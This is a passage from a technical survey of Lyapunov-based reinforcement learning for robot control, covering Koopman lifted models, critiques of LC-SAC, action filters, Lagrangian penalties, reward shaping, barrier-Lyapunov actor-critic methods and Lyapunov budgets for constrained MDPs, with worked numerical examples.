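The model comes to rest at z = 0, but no state of the robot corresponds to z = 0. The lifted state contains both the error variables and the radial functions, and the radial functions are not zero when the errors are. V is therefore positive at the target, where the error is zero. Kushwaha and Biron correct this by subtracting its value there, the constant V(0), from V everywhere.

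With η = 0, the correction has no effect on the penalty, because the violation depends on V(next) − V(now) and the constant cancels. The correction also does not make V positive everywhere away from the target. Suppose the error e is a single number, the lift is e together with exp(−(e − 1)²), and P is the identity matrix. V is then 0.135 at e = 0 and 0.099 at e = −0.1. After the subtraction, V is negative at e = −0.1, and a step from there to the target counts as a violation. Subtracting g(0) from the lift before fitting the model would make V zero at the target and, with P positive definite, positive elsewhere.

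When the reference moves, the model has no information about where it is heading, because it receives only the error and the action. In the cart example from the opening section, V = p² + (p + v)², where p and v are now errors relative to a moving reference. At zero error V is zero, and the model predicts that any action u raises it to 0.01u². If the reference is accelerating at 1 metre per second squared, the cart needs u = 1 to stay on it. That action keeps the real error at zero, but it incurs the penalty for a violation because the model predicts that V will rise. Kushwaha and Biron also attribute the lower returns in tracking to a V that does not account for the reference's motion.

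### Rescaling an unstable model

The fitted matrix A for the cart-pole had a spectral radius of 1.31, so without control its fastest-growing pattern grows by 31% per step. For the 3D drone, the spectral radius was 1.16. Kushwaha and Biron say that the Riccati equation has no stabilising solution for such a matrix, so they divide the whole matrix by its spectral radius, which reduces the radius to 1.

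The equation can have a stabilising solution even when A is unstable, but only if the controller can influence every growing pattern. In the one-variable example, a = 1.2 and the solution stabilises the system. A correct model of the cart-pole includes some growth, because an upright pole falls over if nothing moves the cart.

In the one-variable example, rescaling replaces x(next) = 1.2x + u with x(next) = x + u. The new solution is P ≈ 1.62, but any positive P gives the same test for whether V rises. With u = 0, the rescaled model predicts that the state stays constant, so V does not change and the penalty is zero, but the real state grows by 20% a step. For positive x, the penalty is zero for any action between −2x and 0. The real state shrinks only for actions between −2.2x and −0.2x, so a tenth of the penalty-free range fails to stabilise the system.

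Rescaling affects the stable parts of the model too. If the original matrix correctly predicts that a drone hovering a metre from its target stays there, the rescaled matrix predicts that it moves about 14 centimetres closer in one step with no control input. When u = 0, dividing A by 1.16 divides the predicted V by 1.16², so the penalty stays at zero even where the original model predicts that V rises by up to 35%. For the cart-pole, the limit is 72%.

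Kushwaha and Biron credit three changes, including the rescaling, with making the 3D tasks learnable. Before these changes, the violation at step 4,000 was 868. With λ at its maximum of 50, that gives a penalty of 43,400 against task rewards of 5 to 10, and the final score in 3D tracking was about 34. After the changes, the violation at the same step was close to zero, and the score reached 125.5 for LC-SAC and 135.9 for LC-SAC-Mean. The other two changes were the subtraction of V(0), which cancels, and a larger weight on the tracking error in Q. So part of the fall in violations probably comes from a model in which V decreases more easily, and that part is not evidence that the real drone is more stable.

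The average one-step prediction errors were about 0.002 for the cart-pole, 0.005 for the 2D drone and 0.023 for the 3D drone, whose rotation rates were the hardest to predict. A small average error over recorded data does not bound the error at the states and actions that a new policy will choose.

### When no linear model is exact

More data and more lifting functions would seem the natural way to improve the model. For many controlled systems, this cannot remove the error. Strässer, Worthmann and colleagues (2025), in *An overview of Koopman-based control*, explain why control inputs cause trouble even when they enter the original equations linearly. Take x(next) = ax + u and add x² to the lift. Its next value is

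(ax + u)² = a²x² + 2axu + u².

The effect of u on this variable depends on x, but in z(next) = Az + Bu an action has the same effect in every state.

Shang and colleagues prove which discrete-time systems have an exact linear lifted model. Under mild technical conditions, some change of coordinates must split the system into two parts. One part responds linearly to the control input and to its own state. The other contains all the nonlinearity and evolves independently of the input and the first part. In their example, x₂ is the part that evolves independently. For the lift to be finite, the nonlinear part must also have an exact finite lift of its own.

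The system x(next) = x² + u fails the test although u enters it linearly. After two steps the state is

x⁴ + 2x²u₀ + u₀² + u₁,

where u₀ and u₁ are the two actions. A linear lifted model can never produce the u₀² term. Shang and colleagues also prove that if a system has no exact linear lifted model, such models cannot approximate it arbitrarily well either. Some error then remains however many functions one adds.

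Drones are systems of this kind. Extra thrust lifts a level drone but pushes a tilted one sideways, and the controller's own actions determine the tilt. A constant B cannot represent this change in the effect of thrust. On a cart-pole, the effect of a push also depends on the pole's angle, which the push changes.

A linear model can still be good enough close to the target. Strässer and colleagues report many successful applications of linear EDMD models, including soft robots and drones, but add that combining such a model with a Riccati-based controller gives no guarantee for the real system and may fail in practice.

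### How much error the condition tolerates

The margin η determines how much model error a policy can withstand. For a quadratic V, the square root of V behaves like a distance. If the policy meets the margin in the model, each step multiplies that distance by at most √(1 − η). Suppose the model's error adds at most a fraction δ of the current distance. Then V still falls on the real system if

√(1 − η) + δ < 1.

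With η = 0.1, the policy tolerates errors of up to 5%. With η = 0, as in LC-SAC, it tolerates none.

The Riccati controller in the one-variable example shrinks the distance to 41% of its value, so it tolerates errors of up to 59%. In the drone's model for 3D tracking, the Riccati controller shrinks the slowest pattern by only 1.3% a step, so an error of more than 1.3% in that direction can cancel the decrease. No policy that behaves like the Riccati controller in that direction could meet a margin above 2.6%. The rescaling alone changes the predictions by far more than that.

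In this model, P also weights some directions in the lifted space up to 1.9 million times as heavily as others. An error that looks small in ordinary units can therefore be about 1,400 times larger when measured by √V.

*On the Exponential Stability of Koopman Model Predictive Control* (2025) proves that the Riccati controller makes the real system exponentially stable in some region around the target, under two assumptions. The first is that the size of the lifted state near the target is at most a constant times the size of the state. The second is that the one-step prediction error is at most a small enough multiple of the distance to the target, so that the decrease in the model outweighs the error. LC-SAC's lift does not meet the first assumption, since its radial functions are not zero at the target. LC-SAC's policy also differs from the Riccati controller, so it would need a positive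 margin to leave room for the error.

### Designs that include the error

Several other methods account for the model's error in the design. The simplest step is to keep the error in the equations. *Conformal Koopman for Embedded Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (2026) does this by adding a residual d(x, u) to the linear lifted model. Proving stability then requires a bound on the residual.

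SafEDMD, a method that Strässer and colleagues describe in their survey, gets such a bound from data. It uses a *bilinear* model, which adds products of the control inputs and the lifted variables:

z(next) ≈ Az + B₀u + u₁B₁z + u₂B₂z + …

Here u₁, u₂ and so on are the separate control inputs. The effect of an action can now depend on the state. SafEDMD fits the model to separate data sets, one with zero input and one for each control input held at a fixed value. The model's lifting functions are all zero at the target. The bound on the model's error is also zero there, and it grows in proportion to the lifted state and the input.

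A *robust* controller stabilises every system within a given error bound, including the real system if the bound is correct. *Koopman-based control of nonlinear systems with closed-loop guarantees* (2024) uses this argument to guarantee stability for an unknown nonlinear system, and extends it to performance targets such as a limit on how strongly disturbances affect the output. *Kernel-based error bounds of bilinear Koopman surrogate models for nonlinear data-driven control* (2025) replaces probabilistic bounds with a deterministic one, provided that the samples cover the region densely enough, which is hard to achieve with twelve state variables.

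Tang (2026), in *Koopman-Lyapunov and Koopman-Riccati Controller Synthesis*, objects that SafEDMD's robust approach treats the products of input and lifted state as uncertain, although the model specifies them exactly. To do so, SafEDMD has to confine the lifted state to an ellipsoid chosen in advance, which makes the controller more conservative than necessary and rules out a guarantee that covers every starting state.

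Predictive control plans ahead with the model at every step instead of using a fixed controller. *Kernel EDMD for data-driven nonlinear Koopman MPC with stability guarantees* (2025) proves that the real state approaches a neighbourhood of the target if the error bound shrinks in proportion to the state. *Data-driven Model Predictive Control* (2025) addresses convergence to the target itself, also with an imperfect model.

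**A candidate computed with its controller.** Tang's own method is the closest alternative to LC-SAC's candidate, because it also computes a control Lyapunov function from data. It replaces plain radial functions with products. For each recorded state xᵢ, the lift contains the function

(x · xᵢ) × ρ(distance between x and xᵢ),

where x · xᵢ is the dot product and ρ is a radial function. The dot product makes every one of these functions zero at the target, so V is zero there without any correction.

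The method then looks for P and the control actions together. This is awkward because the two multiply each other in the decrease condition. Linear control theory has a standard remedy, which is easiest to follow with one variable in continuous time. Let x change at the rate ax + bu, with u = Fx and V = Px². Requiring V to fall at a rate of at least qx² gives

2P(a + bF) + q ≤ 0.

Multiply by X², where X = 1/P, and write U = FX:

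2(aX + bU) + qX² ≤ 0.

The condition no longer contains a product of unknowns, and the set of allowed pairs (X, U) is convex, so a standard solver can search it reliably. For example, with a = 0.2 and b = q = 1, X = 1 and U = −0.7 satisfy the condition exactly, which gives P = 1 and the controller u = −0.7x. Tang extends this to the lifted system. The solver returns V and an action for each recorded state, and interpolation gives the actions for states between them.

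This also has gaps, because the condition covers only the recorded states and the proof of convergence needs further assumptions, including that the lifted closed-loop system is exponentially stable. Tang points out that solving the optimisation problem does not guarantee this stability, and leaves open how to enforce it. The matrices also have one row per recorded state, so using all 38,702 transitions behind LC-SAC's 3D tracking model would make them far too large.

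Lifted models can also help reinforcement learning without supplying a Lyapunov function. *Koopman-Assisted Reinforcement Learning* (2024) builds the lifted model into soft actor-critic's value functions, where it helps predict future reward. The policy's loss does not change, so the method does not require any scalar function of the state to decrease.

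## Ways to impose the decrease condition on a policy

Once an engineer has a candidate V, they can use the decrease condition to limit the actions open to the learner, correct an action just before the motor receives it, add a penalty to the training loss, change the reward, or decide when another controller takes over. This choice determines whether a half-trained policy can break the condition and how much computation each action needs.

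### Restricting the available actions

Perkins and Barto gave their learner a few controllers and proved in advance that each one lowers V. With a model and a short list of actions, a learner can instead test the actions as it runs. For example, suppose the cart is at rest at p = 1 and V = p² + pv + v². Of the accelerations −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, only −1 and −0.5 lower V. The learner then picks whichever of the two its critic rates higher.

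### Filtering the action

If the action can take any value in a range, the policy can propose an action u₀ and an action filter can replace it with the nearest one that meets the condition. This is simplest in continuous time when the controls enter the equations linearly. The decrease condition then has the form

a + b·u ≤ 0,

where b measures how strongly each action variable affects V, and a contains everything that does not depend on the action.

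If u₀ meets the condition, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise the nearest allowed action lies on the boundary a + b·u = 0, and the shortest way there is along b. Putting u = u₀ − tb into the boundary equation gives t = (a + b·u₀)/‖b‖². One formula covers both cases:

u = u₀ − b × max(0, a + b·u₀)/‖b‖².

In continuous time the cart's position changes at the rate v and its velocity at the rate u, so V changes at the rate

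2pv + v² + (p + 2v)u.

At (1, −2) the first two terms cancel, so a = 0, and b = −3. A proposed u = −2 makes V rise at rate 6, and the filter returns −2 + 3 × 6/9 = 0. If V must instead fall at a rate of at least 0.5V, then a becomes 1.5 because V = 3, the violation is 7.5, and the filter returns −2 + 3 × 7.5/9 = 0.5.

A digital controller holds each action for a whole step, which the formula doesn't account for. Over a step of 0.1 seconds, u = 0 takes the cart to (0.8, −2) and V rises to 3.04. With u = 0.5, V falls to 2.88, but the condition requires 2.85 or less. *Stable and Safe Reinforcement Learning via a Barrier-Lyapunov Actor-Critic Approach* (Zhao, Gatsis and Papachristodoulou, 2023) warns of this mismatch when time steps are long.

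The nearest allowed action is not always the best one. It is the best when there is a single action variable and the critic's estimate has one peak, at u₀. With several variables, a slightly more distant allowed action may have a higher estimated value, and a learner that chooses among the allowed actions itself can find it.

A filter works from the first training step, however bad the policy is, but it relies on the model. If an unmodelled push of −0.5 also acts on the real cart at (1, −2), V's rate of change is 1.5 higher than predicted, which cancels the whole required decrease.

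On the line p = −2v, b is zero, so the action has no immediate effect on V. V falls there at the rate V, so a required rate of 0.5V is met. A required rate of 1.5V is impossible on the line and needs very large actions near it. At (2.01, −1) the filter would have to set u to −152 or lower, and at (1.99, −1) to 147 or higher. V is a CLF for a given rate only if a ≤ 0 wherever b is zero, so it is worth checking this condition before building the filter.

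Suppose the motor limits u to between −1 and 1. At the state (2, 1), V changes at the rate 5 + 4u, so it rises even under full braking (u = −1), and no allowed action satisfies the decrease condition. Filters usually handle this by adding a *slack variable*, the amount by which an action may violate the condition, and penalizing it.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) put a filter of this kind around soft actor-critic (SAC) in *Stability Enhancement in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Control Lyapunov Function*. The filter minimises ‖u − u₀‖² + Kε, where ε is the slack and K is its penalty weight. Because the penalty is linear in ε, the filter uses no slack when some available action satisfies the decrease condition and K is high enough. In the example at (1, −2) with a required rate of 0.5V, any K above 1.67 is high enough.

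The spacecraft controller in *Safety-Guaranteed Imitation Learning from Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) penalizes the square of the slack instead. A small amount of slack then adds almost no penalty, so the filter uses some whenever it has to correct an action. With a penalty weight of 100, it would return 0.497 in the same example, and V would fall at 1.49 instead of the required 1.5. With either penalty, a filter with slack always returns an action, even at states like (2, 1) where the guarantee no longer holds.

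Chen and colleagues get V from a linearised model and the Riccati equation. They prove that the state stays in a sublevel set if every state in the set has an action that meets the decrease condition. The proof covers only the nominal model, which omits the unknown forces the method is meant to handle. To account for these forces, the filter compares V's actual rate of change with the desired one and adjusts how strict the constraint is. It also penalises abrupt changes in the action, because filtering can make control jerky.

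### Adding a penalty during training

A Lagrangian penalty changes the policy's training and leaves its actions alone. Let J be the quantity that training minimises and C a measure of constraint violation, such as the average rise in V over a batch. Training lowers J + λC by adjusting the policy, and after each policy update it adjusts the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + κC),

where κ is a step size. The weight can fall only if C goes negative, which is impossible when the method clips every violation at zero.

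The updates to the policy and to λ can oscillate without converging. Suppose a policy has one parameter θ, its return is θ, and the constraint is θ ≤ 1, so C = θ − 1. With step sizes of 0.1, each round adds 0.1(1 − λ) to θ and then 0.1(θ − 1) to λ. The solution is θ = 1 with λ = 1, but starting from θ = 0.5 and λ = 1, θ oscillates indefinitely between about 0.5 and 1.5, with a period of 63 updates. While θ is above 1, λ keeps increasing, and by the time θ returns to 1, λ is high enough to push it well below. Half of the policies along the way violate the constraint, even though the average θ is 1.

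The *augmented Lagrangian* damps the swing by adding ρC²/2 to the loss. With ρ = 1 in the example, the swing shrinks by about 96% over 63 updates. Zhao and colleagues chose this method because the plain Lagrangian method's step sizes are hard to tune.

A constraint of this kind is soft in several ways, although some papers call it hard, as Kushwaha and Biron do for LC-SAC. The learner can violate it with little penalty until λ has grown. As earlier sections showed, a high enough reward can outweigh the penalty, and a batch average can hide sharp rises in V. After training, nothing checks the network's actions. The advantage is that choosing an action takes no more computation than it would without the constraint.

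### Rewarding a falling V

Changing the reward is easier still, since any reinforcement learning algorithm then works unmodified. The best-known way is *potential-based shaping*, from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. It adds γΦ(next) − Φ(now) to the reward at each step, where the potential Φ is a function of the state. Setting Φ = −V gives a bonus of V(now) − γV(next). Over T steps the discounted bonuses cancel in pairs:

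[V(0) − γV(1)] + γ[V(1) − γV(2)] + … = V(0) − γ^T V(T).

If V is bounded, the last term vanishes as T grows, and every run from the same start receives a total bonus of exactly V(0) under any policy. Shaping therefore leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, and the same policies are optimal with or without it. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the system or the reward, no other bonus that depends only on the transition is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy, apart from rescaling the reward or adding a constant.

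Shaping therefore cannot enforce stability. In the opening section, the cart earned the maximum return of 100 whether it settled on the spot or shuttled back and forth across it. With shaping, both policies still earn equal returns, 100 + V(0), from the same start.

A cart that never moves still receives the full bonus. If it stays at rest one metre away, V is 1 and the bonus at γ = 0.99 is 0.01 per step, which adds up to 1 over the discounted run. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common misstatement by noting that a run that goes in circles can collect positive bonuses on individual steps.

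The theorem needs more care when V is unbounded, because γ^T V(T) may not vanish. With V = x² and γ = 0.99, the term still vanishes if the state grows by 0.4% a step, so shaping does not penalize this slow divergence. If the state grows by more than about 0.5% a step, the term grows without limit and shaping does penalize the policy.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that, to preserve the optimal policy, the potential must be zero in every terminal state, including those that end an episode early. Suppose an episode ends when the cart runs off its track, and V is 4 just before. The shaping term must then add 4 to the last reward, as if the cart had reached the target. An engineer who wants stability may prefer to break this rule and assign the crash a high V.

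Shaping can still speed up learning. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a shaped learner makes the same updates as an unshaped one whose initial value estimates include the potential. Shaping with a good V therefore has the same effect as starting with better value estimates. LC-SAC's shaping variant, which did well on the cart-pole and failed on the drones, used a bonus of this type.

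### Rewards that change the optimal policy

Other bonuses can alter the optimal policy, sometimes for the worse. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a bicycle simulation by Randløv and Alstrøm that rewarded progress towards a goal but did not penalise riding away from it. The learner rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius. A reward for every fall in V, with no penalty for rises, would encourage the same behaviour.

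*Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning* adds W(next) − W(now) to the cost, where W is an approximate control Lyapunov function (CLF). Without discounting, this is potential-based shaping and leaves the optimal policies unchanged. At a discount factor of γ = 0, the learner looks only one step ahead and minimizes the immediate cost plus the change in W. The paper's cart-pole experiment used γ = 0. A potential-based bonus would then be just W(now), which no action can affect, so the experiment is not equivalent to potential-based shaping, although *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* describes it that way.

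Westenbroek and colleagues prove that optimal policies are stabilising at every discount factor if, at each state, some action lowers W by at least the ordinary cost of that step. In the section on critics, the system x(next) = 1.004x + u had cost x² + 1,000,000u² and γ = 0.99, and under its optimal policy the state grew by 0.36% a step. Adding the change in W = 8,140x², the undiscounted value function, to that cost makes the lowest possible cost of a step zero. The action that achieves it is the undiscounted optimal one, so the state shrinks by 0.41% a step even at γ = 0. However, this W already contains the solution to the long-run problem.

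In practice, W can be approximate. Westenbroek and colleagues built W from a simplified linear model of a four-legged robot and used five minutes of data from the real robot to improve an existing controller's speed tracking. After they attached a load equal to a third of the robot's mass, one minute of data cut the tracking error to about a third. They took W for a real cart-pole from a critic trained in simulation, and one ten-second run was enough to learn the swing-up. The proof does not cover such approximations in general, and the method loses its benefit if W is a poor guess.

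Recent work on humanoid robots rewards a low V as well as a falling one. *CLF-RL* (Li, Olkin and colleagues, 2025) trains a Unitree G1 humanoid to follow a planned walking motion. V is a quadratic form in the tracking error. One reward term is largest when V is zero, and another penalises the policy when V falls more slowly than a set rate. *Chasing Stability* (2025) applies the same idea to running.

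In simulation, adding the decrease term to the tracking term brought the robot's steady speed closer to the command but barely changed how it reached that speed. On the real robot, a backpack of 1.8 or 3.6 kilograms had almost no effect on the new policy. A policy trained with a conventional hand-tuned reward drifted off course under the heavier load and hit a table. That policy had no planned motion to follow, so the test does not show how much of the gain came from V.

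*Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* supplies a theory for such rewards. Its discrete-time version charges

βV(now) + ρ max(0, V(next) − (1 − λ)V(now))

per step, where λ is now the required fractional decrease. If some controller always achieves that decrease, the optimal cost J is at most βV/(1 − γ(1 − λ)). The present step costs at least βV, and so at least (1 − γ(1 − λ))J. As in the continuous-time argument described earlier, J must then fall:

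J(next) ≤ (1 − λ)J(now).

So J decays geometrically at any discount factor between 0 and 1, and the state converges exponentially if V lies between two multiples of the squared distance. The argument uses only the βV term, so it also holds when ρ = 0. In theory, stability therefore comes from penalizing V, provided V is a true CLF, and the explicit penalty on its rate of change is optional.

A version of the proof for the rewards used in practice adds a penalty on control effort, which must be small relative to V. The tracking reward has the form exp(−V/σ²) for some scale σ, so it flattens out far from the target. With γ = 0.99, λ = 0.1 and no effort penalty, the proof holds only where V is at most about 2.4σ².

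The theorem is less informative about a trained humanoid because it applies to the exact optimal policy, although a policy that stays close to the optimal one still brings the state near the target. Li and colleagues also derive V as if the motors directly controlled each tracked quantity's acceleration, so V may not be a CLF for the whole robot, which has foot impacts and an unactuated body.

### Switching to a backup controller

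Switching hands control to a backup controller when the learned policy's action fails the test. Perkins and Barto's robot-arm learner and CALF, both described earlier, work this way. Switching changes the policy's action more than filtering does. At (1, −2), where the filter changed u = −2 to 0.5, the backup policy u = −p − 2v would change it to 3.

If the motor is limited and the backup works only inside some sublevel set, the learner must also hand over control before the cart leaves that set, which requires predicting the next state. Chen and colleagues object that switching can restrict exploration too much.

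### The Barrier-Lyapunov Actor-Critic

Zhao and colleagues combine a Lagrangian penalty with a backup controller in the Barrier-Lyapunov Actor-Critic (BLAC), which has to keep the system safe as well as stable. For safety it uses *control barrier functions*. A barrier function h is positive at safe states and negative at unsafe ones, and the policy must satisfy

h(next) ≥ (1 − η)h(now), with η between 0 and 1.

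The system then never moves from a safe state to an unsafe one. With η = 0.1, a car with 5 metres to spare behind another may lose at most half a metre of that margin in one step.

For stability, BLAC trains a second critic L to estimate the discounted sum of future distances from the target, and requires L(next) ≤ (1 − β)L(now). The engineer supplies the barrier functions and an approximate model in which the controls enter linearly. A *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, learns the model's error from data.

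Training builds on SAC and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of stored states and let the current policy choose an action at each.
2. Predict the next states with the corrected model.
3. Measure how far each prediction violates each constraint, count compliant ones as zero, and average over the batch.
4. Update the policy with the augmented Lagrangian, then raise the weights λ and ρ.

BLAC counts states that satisfy the decrease condition as zero, so λ never falls. It also multiplies ρ by a constant above 1 at every update. Even a factor of 1.001 would raise ρ 22,000-fold in 10,000 updates, so the penalty's strength depends heavily on how long training has run.

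The stability theorem comes from the Lyapunov actor-critic (LAC) and has the same problem with averages. It also requires L to be at most a fixed multiple of the immediate cost. Zhao and colleagues say this requirement is met because L and the cost are both bounded, but it fails where the cost is close to zero and L is not, such as just before a robot passes through the target without stopping.

**When safety and stability conflict.** Suppose a robot can move in any direction on a plane, the target is the origin, and V is the squared distance to it. A wall runs from (1, −1) to (1, 1), and the robot is at (1, 0), on the far side. Moving towards the target would hit the wall, and going around either end would first raise V from 1 to 2. No action both avoids the wall and decreases V, so a robot that prioritizes safety stays where it is. Using the length of the shortest path around the wall as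 V would solve this, because that length decreases all the way to the target, but an engineer has to know the obstacles to construct it.

Zhao and colleagues describe this trap and a second conflict, in which the reference to be tracked moves into a dangerous area and following it would break the safety constraint. In either case, BLAC switches to a backup controller that solves a small optimisation problem at each step. This controller looks for an action close to a preset one, subject to the barrier conditions, with an added term that favours lowering L. Stability is therefore preferred but not required. The barrier conditions remain constraints, but they also have slack variables, so safety is not guaranteed.

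BLAC was tested in two simulations with ten random seeds each. In the first, a wheeled robot must reach a destination among obstacles. When it gets trapped, the backup controller starts from the largest allowed action to push the robot out, and returns control once the robot is far enough away or a time limit expires. In the second, BLAC drives the fourth car in a line of five and must stay 9 to 10 metres behind the third without getting too close to the fifth.

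BLAC earned higher rewards in fewer episodes than LAC and three general methods for constrained learning, and it broke the safety constraints far less often. But none of those four methods had barrier functions, and BLAC also had a model, so it is more informative to compare BLAC with a version that lacks only the Lyapunov constraint. In the car task, that version's safety violations also dropped quickly to zero, so the barrier functions account for the safety there. It earned less reward than full BLAC in both tasks. Zhao and colleagues measure stability by reward, so this result shows that the constraint improved task performance but doesn't verify that L decreased.

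BLAC was tested only with barrier functions whose next value depends on the current action, and other kinds were left to future work. A wall on the cart's track would need another kind, because the cart's next position does not depend on its current acceleration.

The conflict also arises outside BLAC. The spacecraft filter described above allows slack in the Lyapunov condition but not in the barrier condition. Kushwaha and Biron list deadlock as an open problem for barrier filters, and the feasibility of joint constraints under model error as an open problem for combined methods. Work cited in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) shows that barrier filters can create endless cycles and new stable resting points away from the target.

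### The methods compared

The table assumes that V is valid. Methods with a guarantee during training also need an accurate model or a proof in advance. A later section covers projection under a cost budget, which limits a run's expected total cost.

| Method | Model needed | Protection during training | Cost per action | What is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted actions | Yes, to test actions or prove in advance that they lower V | From the first step | One test per action, or none after a proof | V falls at every step |
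| Action filter | Yes | From the first step | One formula, or a small optimisation problem if actions have limits | V falls wherever the filter needs no slack |
| Lagrangian penalty | Optional; recorded steps can replace it | None until the weight has grown | None | Nothing at individual states |
| Potential-based shaping | No | None | None | The optimal policy stays the same, stable or not |
| CLF as a cost | Only to design V | None | None | The exact optimal policy is stable, under conditions on V and the other costs |
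| Backup controller | Usually, to design the backup and time the switch | From the first step, if the switch comes in time | One test, plus the backup's own computation | Whatever the backup guarantees from the state where it takes over |

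## Lyapunov functions for a budget on expected cost

In one branch of this literature, a Lyapunov function bounds how much of something unwanted, such as collisions, a run is expected to accumulate from each state onwards. It does not concern whether the system settles at a target. The setting is a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), in which the system earns rewards but also incurs a constraint cost d(x) ≥ 0 at each state x. The policy must keep the expected total of these costs over a run within a budget d₀.

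Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) introduced the use of Lyapunov functions to enforce a budget on expected cost in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The budget limits an average, so a policy can stay within it and still have rare runs with many collisions. They also show how to limit the probability of ever entering a hazardous region. An extra bit in the state records whether the run has already entered the region, and only the first entry has a cost of 1. The expected total cost then equals the probability of entering, so a budget of 0.01 keeps that probability at or below 1%.

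### From one budget to a condition at every state

A budget applies to a whole run, but a policy picks one action at a time. To bridge the gap, Chow and colleagues start from a *baseline policy* that already respects the budget. They add an extra charge ε(x) of zero or more to the constraint cost at each state. L(x) is then the expected total of both charges from x to the end of the run under the baseline:

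L(x) = d(x) + ε(x) + (expected L(next) under the baseline).

L is zero once the run has ended, and ε must be small enough that L(x₀) ≤ d₀ at the starting state x₀. A new policy is admissible if, at every state,

d(x) + (expected L(next) under the new policy) ≤ L(x).

To prove that an admissible policy respects the budget, apply this inequality at the start, then at the next state, and so on. With E for the expected value under the new policy,

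L(x₀) ≥ d(x₀) + E[L(x₁)] ≥ d(x₀) + E[d(x₁)] + E[L(x₂)] ≥ …

At the end of the run, L is zero and the right-hand side is the expected total constraint cost. That total is therefore at most L(x₀), which is at most d₀. The proof assumes that every run ends within some fixed number of steps, but it also works if a discount factor below 1 replaces that assumption.

The inequality resembles the decrease condition, because L must fall on average by at least the constraint cost of each step. But where that cost is zero, L need not fall at all. Suppose the cart incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends more than a metre from the spot. If it shuttles between −0.5 and 0.5 metres until time runs out, it never settles, yet it incurs no cost and stays within any budget, and L = 0 satisfies the inequality throughout.

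Subtracting the equation for L from the inequality shows what ε does. The expected L(next) under the new policy may exceed the baseline's by at most ε(x). So ε(x) is the *slack* at x, the part of the unspent budget that the new policy may use there. (In the action filters of the previous section, slack meant a permitted violation. Here it stays within the budget.)

### How much slack each state gets

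Let D be the baseline's expected constraint cost, so that d₀ − D is unspent. Chow and colleagues choose ε with a *linear programme*, which maximises a linear quantity subject to linear limits. It makes the sum of ε(x) over all states as large as possible, subject to

sum of n(x)ε(x) ≤ d₀ − D,

where n(x) is the expected number of visits to x in a baseline run. A unit of slack at x uses up n(x) units of budget, so the solution puts all the slack on the least-visited state. If 6 units are unspent and the baseline visits that state once in a hundred runs, it gets a slack of 600 and every other state gets none. This maximises the sum but gives the policy little useful freedom.

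Chow and colleagues also solve the case where ε is the same at every state. The slack is then the unspent budget divided by the mean length of a baseline run. With a budget of 10, a baseline cost of 4 and a mean length of 20 steps, the slack is (10 − 4)/20 = 0.3 per step. If the mean length takes too much computation, the maximum length can replace it, but a maximum of 200 steps would cut the slack to 0.03. If the baseline uses the whole budget, there is no slack, and a new policy cannot raise the expected future cost at any state, even if it would save as much elsewhere.

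Suppose a state has no constraint cost of its own, and the baseline's expected cost over the remaining 8 steps is 2. L is then 2 + 8 × 0.3 = 4.4, and after one baseline step it averages 4.1. A shortcut leads to a state where the baseline's expected cost is 3 over 4 steps. L there is 3 + 4 × 0.3 = 4.2, which is below 4.4, so the shortcut is admissible. If the expected cost from that state were 3.5, L would be 4.7, and the policy could not take the shortcut every time. It could still take the shortcut half the time and the baseline step otherwise, since 4.7 and 4.1 average 4.4.

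Chow and colleagues maximise ε because, they say, a larger ε admits more policies and so is more likely to admit the best one. This is true for a constant ε with discounting, because raising ε then raises L by the same amount at every state and only enlarges the allowance. Without discounting, L includes ε for every remaining step, so a larger ε can exclude a policy that lengthens the run. In the example, a detour might lead to a state from which the baseline has an expected cost of 1.9 over 10 steps. With no slack, the detour is admissible because 1.9 is below the limit of 2. With a slack of 0.3 per step, L after the detour is 1.9 + 10 × 0.3 = 4.9, which is above the limit of 4.4.

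### When the best policy is admissible

The construction guarantees that the budget holds, but the best policy within the budget may not be admissible. Chow and colleagues prove that some choice of ε makes L equal to the best policy's own constraint cost, but calculating it requires knowing that policy. They also prove that a related choice admits the best policy if the baseline is close enough to it. They measure closeness by *total variation distance*, half the sum of the differences in action probabilities. At every state it must be at most

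(d₀ − D)/(2T²d_max),

where T is the maximum run length and d_max is the largest constraint cost of a single step. With 6 units unspent, a d_max of 1 and runs of at most 40 steps, the limit is about 0.002. Two deterministic policies that choose different actions at a state are at a distance of 1 there. A further requirement reduces the permitted distance to zero if some policy could incur the maximum cost at every step of the longest run.

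This assumption is hard to check because it concerns the distance to a policy that nobody has found yet. It is sufficient but not necessary, so the best policy may be admissible even when the assumption fails.

### Safe policy iteration and safe value iteration

In practice, Chow and colleagues improve the baseline in rounds. Their *safe policy iteration* repeats three steps:

1. Calculate the current policy's expected costs, and from them the slack and L.
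2. At each state, choose the action probabilities with the best long-run return among the admissible ones.
3. Make the new policy the baseline.

The current policy is always admissible, so the second step always has a solution. Every policy in the sequence stays within the budget and has a return at least as high as the one before, but the sequence may end before reaching the best policy. *Safe value iteration* saves time by updating the value estimates once per round instead of fully evaluating each policy. Its policies also stay within the budget, but Chow and colleagues do not prove that each one improves on the last.

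They tested both methods on a 25-by-25 grid with known transition probabilities. A robot must reach a goal on the far edge in as few steps as possible, with a limit of 200. It makes a random move 5% of the time. Each step on an obstacle costs 1, and the budget is 5. Obstacles filled from 0% to 50% of the cells, with 20 trials per setting.

| Method | Budget | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Safe policy iteration | Respected at every density | Good at every density |
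| Safe value iteration | Respected at every density | Near the best with few obstacles, worse with many |
| Lagrangian penalty | Broken as obstacles increased | Near the best in most settings |
| Simpler conservative constraints | Respected | Little better than the starting policy |

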